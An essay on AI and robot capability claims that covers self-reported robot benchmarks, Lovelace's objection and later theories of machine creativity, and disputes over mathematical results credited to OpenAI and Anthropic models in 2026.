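In every row, the company that made the model also chose the tasks and ran the test. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results haven't had independent peer review, and the same caution applies to the other companies' results. The results may still be accurate. Sunday and Figure both fixed their rules for success in advance, and Sunday had a second person check each grade. But each company picked chores that suited its robot, and was unlikely to feature a chore that had gone badly in development.

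Shared tests reduce this problem because every model is tested on the same tasks. RoboCasa365 has 365 household tasks in simulated kitchens, and RoboLab also tests robot models in simulation. In RoboArena, researchers at several universities choose tasks for real robots and compare pairs of models without knowing which is which, so companies can't filter the tasks and evaluators can't favour a famous name. However, these comparisons mainly show which model is better, and the better one may still be too unreliable to use.

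Simulated tests are useful only if they predict what happens on real robots. Nvidia checked this for 14 versions of its robot software on 25 tasks and found a correlation of 0.92 between success in simulation and success in reality. A developer can therefore use the simulation to pick the better version, but the simulated scores could still be too high or too low. If every version scored exactly 20 points higher in simulation than on real robots, the correlation would be 1.

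None of this lets us rank the five models in the table. That would require their makers to submit them to the same test, on tasks chosen by someone else, and publish every result.

### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people, because videos don't record what hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let us feel an object slip and tighten our grip before we drop it. Brooks cited an experiment in which a person lit a match easily, then fumbled with it once her fingertips were numb.

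He also disputes the idea that more data will solve the problem the way it did for speech and images. In those fields, he argues, engineers had spent decades working out how to record and process the signals before neural networks learned from them, and nobody has done the same for touch.

Robots already do many delicate jobs without a sense of touch. GR00T 2 doesn't process direct touch data, yet according to Nvidia, robots using it have lit matches, the task in Brooks's example. People who teleoperate robots often can't feel what the gripper is holding, and any task they complete without that feedback can be done with just cameras and joint positions. Touch might make learning faster or the result more reliable, but it can't be necessary for everything we do with our hands.

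The weaknesses Nvidia reports in GR00T 2 partly support Brooks. The model sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw that is only partly tightened. A person would feel that the screw was loose, but it may look tight on camera. The humanoid version also failed in more than half its attempts to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot. Pressure matters in this task, and the foot hides part of the towel, but balance may have been the bigger problem.

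Success with laundry doesn't settle whether robots need touch data to become dexterous, as Brooks argues. Cloth is difficult because it changes shape, but a camera can see most of what matters, and a rough grip doesn't damage a T-shirt. Better tests would be finding a key at the bottom of a full bag, or tightening screws in soft wood without stripping the hole. Brooks would be wrong if a robot learned to do these reliably from video and joint positions alone. If it learned them only after developers added touch sensors to the robot and to the gloves of the people it learned from, he would be right that touch data was missing, but the robot would still be dexterous.

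## Can a machine originate anything?

Before any general-purpose computer existed, people already doubted that machines could create anything. In the 1830s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, her translation of an article by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea, with long notes of her own. Her notes contain the best-known objection to machine creativity.

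### What Lovelace claimed

In her last note, Lovelace warned readers that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could follow a mathematical analysis, but couldn't anticipate new truths. Its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

Elsewhere in her notes, Lovelace was more generous about what the engine could do. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. She also wrote that people could invent arbitrary formulas and have the engine calculate results that they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond amusement. So she accepted that the engine might produce things nobody had foreseen, but denied that it would be their originator.

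She was also writing about one machine. Later writers turned her remark into an argument about all of them:

1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. Carrying out an order is not originating anything.
3. Therefore, a machine originates nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises depend on what counts as an order.

### Written programs, trained networks and people

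Suppose a programmer wants to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The mathematician Alan Turing mentions this puzzle in a paper on machine intelligence (Turing, 1950). Her program tries 51, then 52, and so on, and stops at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. She told the program to search, but she couldn't have told it the answer, because she didn't know it.

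If "order" refers to the procedure, the first premise is true of this program, but the second is doubtful, because carrying out a procedure can produce a result that nobody had before. If "order" refers to the result, the second premise is plausible but the first is false. The argument works only if "order" changes meaning between the premises. The same distinction applies to Lovelace's own example. She calculated that 25 operation cards would be enough for the engine to compute every term of an endless sequence, the Bernoulli numbers, but nobody can order infinitely many results one by one.

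A defender of the argument can say that the programmer still deserves the credit for 81, since her method was bound to find it. That is reasonable for such a simple search. It is less convincing for a trained network, whose developers choose the data, the error measure and the training procedure but don't write the parameters. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 ended up using sines and cosines. Researchers hadn't specified that method the way a programmer specifies a search, and they had to analyze the network's inner workings to discover it.

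The defender might reply that people ordered the result indirectly, because everything the network did followed from their choices. But that would make any human decision that leads to a result an order, even if nobody foresaw the result. Parents and teachers make many such decisions. When a music teacher explains the rules of the fugue and tells a student to write one, the fugue is still the student's, because the order left most of the notes open.

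The student's taste came from outside, from genes, lessons and all the music they have heard, so it doesn't show that the student adds something of their own while a machine can only rearrange what it was given. If coming from outside rules out originality, nobody has ever been original. Otherwise, the defender needs some other difference between people and machines, such as consciousness or intention, and the argument from orders no longer supports their conclusion.

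Its failure doesn't show that any machine is original. A program that picks notes by simulated dice rolls has no orders about which notes to pick, but we wouldn't call it a composer.

### Turing's replies

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything, which is different from having evidence that they couldn't. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough speed and storage, it could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, the engine could have too.

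Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. Nobody does, so a machine that only works out consequences can still produce results that are new to us.

Turing's remark that machines often surprise him is a good answer to anyone who thinks a program's output can't go beyond what its programmer knew, but surprise is a poor sign of originality. In Turing's example, he carelessly assumes that two voltages are equal and is surprised when they aren't. Bathroom scales can surprise us in the same way. Turing expected critics to say that the creative act was his, and replied that recognising a surprise takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.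 But a book doesn't originate what it contains, so this reply gives the machine no more credit than a book.

Turing's other reply was that machines could learn. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. Its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is also a fair description of neural network developers today. He thought it strange to say that such a machine could do only what we know how to order it to do.

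The teacher's ignorance is evidence that nobody specified the machine's behaviour in detail, but it doesn't make the behaviour creative. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, but nobody would call those replies creative.

Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles comes closer to what people mean by originating. A disturbance dies away in a pile below a certain size but keeps growing in a larger one. Turing suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to respond as those few do, but admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could, and he left open what makes a new idea worth having.

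### Boden's kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, rather than whether it is creative.

Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if it is new in human history. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea isn't H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first, but she has still been imaginative. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation and had already mentioned knitting.

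Both conditions matter for language models. If a model was trained on *Macbeth*, the comparison was in its training data, so producing it isn't even P-creative. A user who puts half of an idea in the prompt has done what the adult did. Outsiders rarely know everything in the training data, so they may be unable to tell whether an idea is new to the model.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. One of them, combinational creativity, puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. A computer can easily combine ideas at random, but finding a pair with an illuminating link is much harder because it takes wide knowledge and some ability to judge the result.

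Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within an existing conceptual space, Boden's term for the set of ideas that a given style, theory or set of rules allows. Someone who writes a new limerick explores a space with a fixed rhythm and rhyme scheme but a practically unlimited number of possible poems.

Transformational creativity changes the conceptual space itself, making previously unthinkable ideas possible. Boden's standard example is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking of chains.

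Boden says that transformation, in which a program changes its own rules, is relatively easy to achieve. Evolutionary programs do this by making random changes and breeding from the best results. In the image-making programs she describes, however, a person chooses the best images in each generation. It is difficult to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to do the choosing.

### Creativity as search

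*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) gave computer scientists the more exact version of this account that they wanted. It separates four things that Boden had not fully distinguished. The right-hand column applies them to my own toy example, a program that writes five-note tunes using C, D, E, F and G.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the toy case |
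|---|---|---|
| U | Every possible item | All 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences |
| R | Rules that decide which items belong to the space | Start and end on C, and always move to the next note up or down |
| T | Rules for searching | Alternate between two notes |
| E | Rules for valuing what the search finds | The tune must contain at least three different notes |

The conceptual space is the set of items in U that satisfy R. Only two tunes do, C D C D C and C D E D C. The program's technique, T, finds the first but never the second. Since the first has only two different notes, the program produces nothing of value, even though a valuable tune exists in its space. Wiggins calls this "generative uninspiration". The remedy is to change T, for example by making the program climb for two moves and then descend. The style stays the same, but the program gets better at it. Wiggins gives the example of an expert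 organist and a beginner who both harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach, following the same rules but using different techniques.

Now suppose that listeners get bored and want tunes that reach G. No technique will help, because neither permitted tune goes that high. This is "conceptual uninspiration", and the remedy is to change R. We could write a second program that searches through possible rules, such as different limits on how far the tune may move at once:

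| Largest move allowed | Tunes in the space | Tunes that reach G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 note | 2 | 0 |
| 2 notes | 11 | 1 |
| 3 notes | 30 | 9 |
| 4 notes | 52 | 31 |

If the second program looks for the strictest rule that permits at least one valued tune, it will choose a limit of two notes. The first program can then find C E G E C, which was impossible under the old rules.

Wiggins's main point is that this second search works just like the first, except that the items are sets of rules and the program values a set by the tunes it makes possible, so transformation is exploration at a higher level. Nothing in this prevents a computer from doing it. But he adds that the creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules, because otherwise it can't search for better ones. Wiggins would call a program lucky if it broke the one-note limit by accident and hit on C E G E C, though its listeners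 might still adopt the new rule.

A follower of Lovelace could correctly object that I wrote the list of four limits, so the second program only explored a larger space that I had laid out. The same objection would apply to a third program that searched for kinds of rule, and to Kekulé, who could only have had thoughts that a brain can have. "Transformational" therefore has to mean transformational relative to a particular set of rules, such as those chemists were using in Kekulé's time.

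Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, reject the idea of forbidden items. They argue that Kekulé was unlikely to think of a benzene ring because it was too unusual, not because it was against the rules. In their model, transformation rearranges the space so that remote ideas become easier to reach. This also happens in ordinary life, as when a coach tells a golfer to hold the club like a bird.

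This version suits language models. A model gives some probability to every token, so in principle no text lies outside its space. But some texts may be extremely unlikely until further training, or a prompt that reframes the problem, makes them more likely. If the user supplies the reframing, the user has done the transforming. Wiggins's framework can also describe such a change, because he counts changing T, and not only R, as transformation. Luke and Cronin also admit that computers may have little use for creativity if people need it only to get around their limited memory and biases.

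Neither account explains where E comes from. I, not the programs, decided that tunes should reach G. Wiggins deliberately leaves the assessment of value for later work, although Boden considers it the hardest part.

### The Lovelace tests

Researchers have proposed two tests based on Lovelace's remark. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, thought that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewards programmers for tricking people. In their Lovelace Test, a machine passes if three things are true:

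- It produces some output.
- It can repeat the process that led to the output, so the output wasn't a hardware fault.
- Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

The last condition requires more than surprise, since a programmer surprised by a result can usually work out afterwards where it came from. *Thinking Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2020), an article about Bringsjord's views, stresses that surprising results aren't the same as creativity.

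The test's weakness is that it doesn't define what counts as an explanation. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. For a learning system, they could work out what data led to the output. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020), by contrast, considers trained generative models closer to passing, because no human expert is behind their output.

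Those who say a language model's output can be explained and those who say it can't can both be right. The model's developers could in theory list every multiplication behind a line of verse, but they usually couldn't say why the model produced that line rather than another. This matters for any test that counts a machine's output as original only if its developers can't explain it. If the list is an explanation, every machine fails. If only a readable account counts, a network that always labels a certain photo of a bus as an ostrich might pass, and nobody would call that creative. A poem could also lose its originality later, when researchers found out how the network had written it, but we wouldn't think a human's poem less original if we had a full account of what happened in the poet's brain.

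Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test uses a series of challenges instead of asking whether the designer can explain the machine's output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets conditions for it. In one of Riedl's examples, the machine must write a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that an average person could realistically meet the request. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is the requested type of work and meets the conditions.

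Each evaluator starts with one condition and adds another for each new test until the machine fails. Riedl scores the machine by averaging the number of the failed test across all evaluators. If a machine fails one evaluator's fourth test, another's sixth and a third's eighth, its score is (4 + 6 + 8) ÷ 3 = 6. Riedl describes this as the mean number of tests passed, but the machine passed only three, five and seven, so that mean is 5. The error doesn't affect comparisons between machines.

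Riedl argued in 2014 that no story generator could pass the test, and that passing would indicate intelligence because stories require common sense, planning and a grasp of what people think and feel. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) likewise says it would be compelling evidence of intelligence if a machine met the conditions as well as an average person does. However, the test has no pass mark, and the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) lists the amount of human work it requires as a drawback.

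A bigger problem is that the evaluator ignores aesthetic quality, so a dull story passes if it includes the required cat. The test mostly measures how well a machine follows complicated instructions, and Lovelace never denied that a machine could do that. Riedl would answer that an evaluator can keep adding conditions until no existing story fits them, so the machine has to produce a new one. This rules out copying, but as with the student's fugue, the originality would be in the parts that the instructions left open, which the evaluator doesn't assess.

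### Does the creator have to mean it?

Many people would say that a machine can't create even if it passes every test. Boden lists their usual reasons: the creativity belongs to the programmer; the machine isn't conscious and has no preferences or values, so it can't judge what it is doing; and art expresses human experience or is communication between human beings. She points out that people who raise these objections all accept, for the sake of argument, that the machine's work might be as good as ours. Better work from machines therefore can't refute the objections.

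People who argue that creativity requires understanding often start from Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. Suppose the rules lead this person to write a fine new Chinese poem. They haven't created it in any sense they would recognise, since they don't know it is a poem. But whoever wrote the rulebook may never have thought of the poem either. A critic can say that the person and the rulebook wrote it together, or that a poem can come into existence without a poet. The poem is still new, even if the example gives us a reason to doubt that the person understands Chinese.

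*Self-recognition in conversational agents* proposes instead that to pass the Lovelace Test, a system must be able to distinguish itself from others, above all from its creator, and claim the idea as its own. This condition seems too easy to meet, since a programmer can make any program print "this was my idea". It also seems too strict, since a composer who wakes up with a tune and assumes she heard it somewhere has still composed it.

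Intention is a more plausible condition. Someone who spills paint hasn't painted anything, even if the result looks good, but a painter who likes the effect of a spill and spends a month developing it has painted something. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* tries to give machines something similar. In its model, a system that is surprised by something it has made forms the goal of exploring that part of the space of possibilities. This describes how a system could set goals that nobody gave it. Whether such goals amount to intentions depends on whether intending requires consciousness, which the model doesn't address.

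On the opposing view, the product is enough to show creativity. Wiggins's working definition of creativity is the performance of tasks that we would call creative if a human performed them. Dorin and Korb (2009) go further and count biological evolution as creative, although it has no intentions. Anyone who accepts this can't require intention for creativity, but a critic can reply that evolution is creative only in a metaphorical sense.

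To judge whether a program is creative, we need to know where its work came from and who selected it, as well as what the work is like. Suppose a program prints a million random three-line poems, and an editor reads them all and publishes the only good one. The poem may be new, surprising and valuable, but the editor did the valuing. If the program had picked out the same poem itself, we would have more reason to call it creative. If the poem turned out to be copied, it would earn the program no credit. We can find out where a work came from and who selected it without knowing whether the machine is conscious.

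How much intention matters also depends on the kind of work. A mathematical proof is just as valid, and a new drug works just as well, even if the system that found it understood nothing. A love letter is different, because the person who receives it wants to know that someone meant it. Someone who thinks all art depends on intention in this way can consistently expect machines to write excellent novels and still deny that writing them counts as creation.

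## Are the discoveries credited to AI new?

Mathematics is a good place to look for original work by machines, because we can judge a proof without deciding what the machine understood. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of claimed solutions to open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. He had developed it with the company's model Claude.

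To judge whether a machine has discovered something, we need to ask whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whose idea it was, and whether it matters. Answering one of these questions helps little in answering the others. A correct proof may have been in print for decades, a new theorem may depend on somebody else's idea, and a result can be both correct and new without interesting anyone.

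### How scoring can produce something unforeseen

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. One of its networks had learned from human games to predict what a person would play, and it gave this move about one chance in 10,000. Another network estimated which side was winning, and AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. The search favoured the move because it led to good positions, even though people would rarely play it.

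DeepMind applied a similar idea to mathematics in 2023 with FunSearch. A language model wrote short programs, other software scored what they produced, and the model received the best ones back as examples to improve on. One task was the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without choosing three in a line. Every coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in each coordinate, they are all equal or all different. In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain no line, but adding any of the other five points would complete one.

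In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody can try every set. The largest known set without a line had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Its developers didn't know which points to choose and needed only software that could recognise a good set. AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

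People chose the problem and the score in all of these cases. The approach also requires a score that a computer can calculate. Mathematical proofs traditionally had no such score, because only a trained reader could tell whether the argument worked. Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, provides one.

### Problems that somebody had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and AI developers like to test their models on them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 had instead found solutions that other people had already published, and that Weil deleted his post. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different achievement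 from solving an open problem.

One way to rule out this kind of mistake is to use problems with unpublished answers. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten such problems from their own research in a challenge called First Proof. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, credits OpenAI with solving five. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* that the correctness of answers to these problems is hard to establish without expert review. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, so a correct answer would be new only to the model. In Boden's terms, it could be P-creative but not H-creative.

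A result that was new to everyone came on 20 May, from an unreleased OpenAI model that found a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, but four points that form two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side have five. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

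Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and says it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved on the result within weeks. OpenAI later listed five papers that built on it, including one showing that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers. Although the company chose the list, the fact that other researchers built on the result is good evidence that it matters.

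### New theorems with old steps

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten more results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model generated the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The company said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

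OpenAI also claimed in its original announcement that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett) reports that mathematicians dispute this, and OpenAI has since changed the wording. One of the ten results improves the limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He calls this research misconduct.

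Another result concerns groups, mathematical objects that describe symmetries, among other things. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. Astra's proof shows that at least one group is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned until he read the proof closely and found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

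The theorem on groups is new even if each ingredient is old, because nobody had combined them in this way before. Much of the credit still belongs to the people who supplied the ingredients, and Fournier-Facio says that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit them in the paper, while the publicity left them out. In the case of the packed balls, failing to cite Miller's paper is a fault whether or not the model had it in its training data. Outsiders can't tell whether the model reproduced the argument from that paper or rediscovered it, which would be more impressive.

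Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had worked on another of the ten problems, describes how far the model went beyond earlier work. The problem concerns games in which two players, who share quantum particles but can't communicate, each answer a referee's questions. The goal is to determine how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially, and left open whether it falls exponentially. With 100 rounds, a polynomial decline such as 1/n gives a 1% chance, while an exponential decline such as 0.9ⁿ gives about 0.003%.

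In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that Astra's proof starts where his earlier paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his method. He says it uses tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively know. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress, so the remaining step wasn't trivial, even with his paper to start from.

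### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the problem. Mint reported that the model worked for about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify the solution.

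Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent some $15 million on computing to reach a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial. Both sides had reasons to want the credit, since Alpöge works for a competitor and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dated records of who had which idea, and of what the model received, could settle the matter, but without them the origin of the idea remains in dispute. A computer check of the proof can't settle it, because a proof can be valid even if it uses a stolen idea.

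The Lean code also doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, as a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed in a study published on 6 October. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the code supports the theorem, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

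### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, each group about one problem. Most of its earlier announcements had mentioned only successes, but this time the company disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke down the release. The table combines their percentages with that total:

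| | Number (approximate) | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 4,000 | 100% |
| Groups with some result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's account | 234 | 5.9% |
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

A failure rate above 90% matters to anyone who wants a particular problem solved, but it doesn't make the successful proofs less original. Human mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try, and nobody produces a valid proof by guessing. The failures do add to the cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, the true figure is about $1,100 to $10,800, which is still cheap.

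Of the 372 results in the release, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. A counterexample can be as important as a proof, as the unit-distance result was, but finding one sometimes only requires searching for an object with the right properties, much like searching for a cap set. The other results are general proofs, so this kind of search can't explain most of the release.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, but types "odd" instead of "prime". Lean will accept a correct proof of the resulting statement, which is trivial. People therefore have to check the statement, the definitions and whether the code matches the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet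 confirmed that the formal statements in it matched the original problems.

The other 58% had even less support. Within a day of releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 others, correcting proofs in some and fixing citations or clarifying assumptions in others. Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but that figure shouldn't be read as an error rate, because few people had read more than a handful of the manuscripts.

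An error in one result can also undermine a proof that relies on it, even if the rest of the proof is sound. The release includes a claimed answer to the famous question of whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other unconfirmed results in the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be a 73% chance that all three were right.

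Mathematicians disagreed about the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile noticed that the ones he looked at gave better credit to other authors. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

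These judgements are more compatible than they sound, because Douglas was describing what the best results mean for the field and Bauerschmidt what it is like to read the worst. Buzzard's small sample suggests that a specialist may have to go through a lot of material to find something useful.

It is also unclear whether the model posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), but it published the prompts for only ten. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did something that nobody had asked FunSearch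 to do, and choosing good questions is a large part of original research. But a model that poses its own questions could pick easy ones, so its success rate would mean less.

### Four questions about one proof

The most celebrated of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which its value is 0) control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros are complex numbers whose first coordinate, the real part, is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the real part is always 1/2. The "quasi-Riemann" result is that the real part never exceeds 7/8 and, because the zeros are symmetrical around 1/2, is never below 1/8.

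This limits how far the number of primes can stray from the predicted number. There are 78,498 primes below 1 million, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives Gauss's prediction as about 78,627. For primes below x, the new result limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). At 1 million, x^(7/8) is about 178,000, which is useless as a limit because it exceeds the number of primes. For much larger numbers, the limit is strong. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the new result limits the error to about 10⁷⁰. The full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

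The evidence that the proof is correct is very good. It has a complete Lean version whose main statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a misstatement. Leech and colleagues also point to a separate replication of the check. Specialists then worked through the argument, which hasn't happened with most AI proofs.

The theorem is new. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver that narrows, never from a strip of fixed width. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though experts had expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

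Some of those ideas came from Dunn himself and from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whose techniques the proof partly relies on. The model probably deserves most of the credit for combining the ideas, but outsiders can't be sure how much, because OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the model used far more computing power, but it could also mean that people gave it more guidance.

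On whether the result matters, Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it, since the algorithms it would give a firmer theoretical basis are already fast. It was the strongest result of its kind for only 45 days.

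### The Riemann hypothesis, as of December

In August, Anthropic announced that Claude, while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had instead found a new way to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that this did not bring a proof of the hypothesis any closer. On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions.

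The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its standard library, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the proof and the statement of the classical hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the library's own version of the hypothesis, and separate checkers validated the argument. These checks answer the concern in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that nobody outside the team had confirmed the code states the right problem.

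Anthropic researchers used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November and found no errors. He is also writing an account for human readers, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts at 265 pages, with several steps still missing. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize, but anyone who still doubted that the proof is correct would need a good reason. There are still doubts about what the proof means and how much of it is Claude's.

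thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces part of Alpöge's letter about who did what. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. His timeline of the work starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival's model may also have contributed. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, in which it matters how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. The proof imitates it with a chain of "theta lifts", which are a way to carry information from functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another. Claude proposed that, for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links. For a sum with 1 million terms, that is 1,000 lifts.

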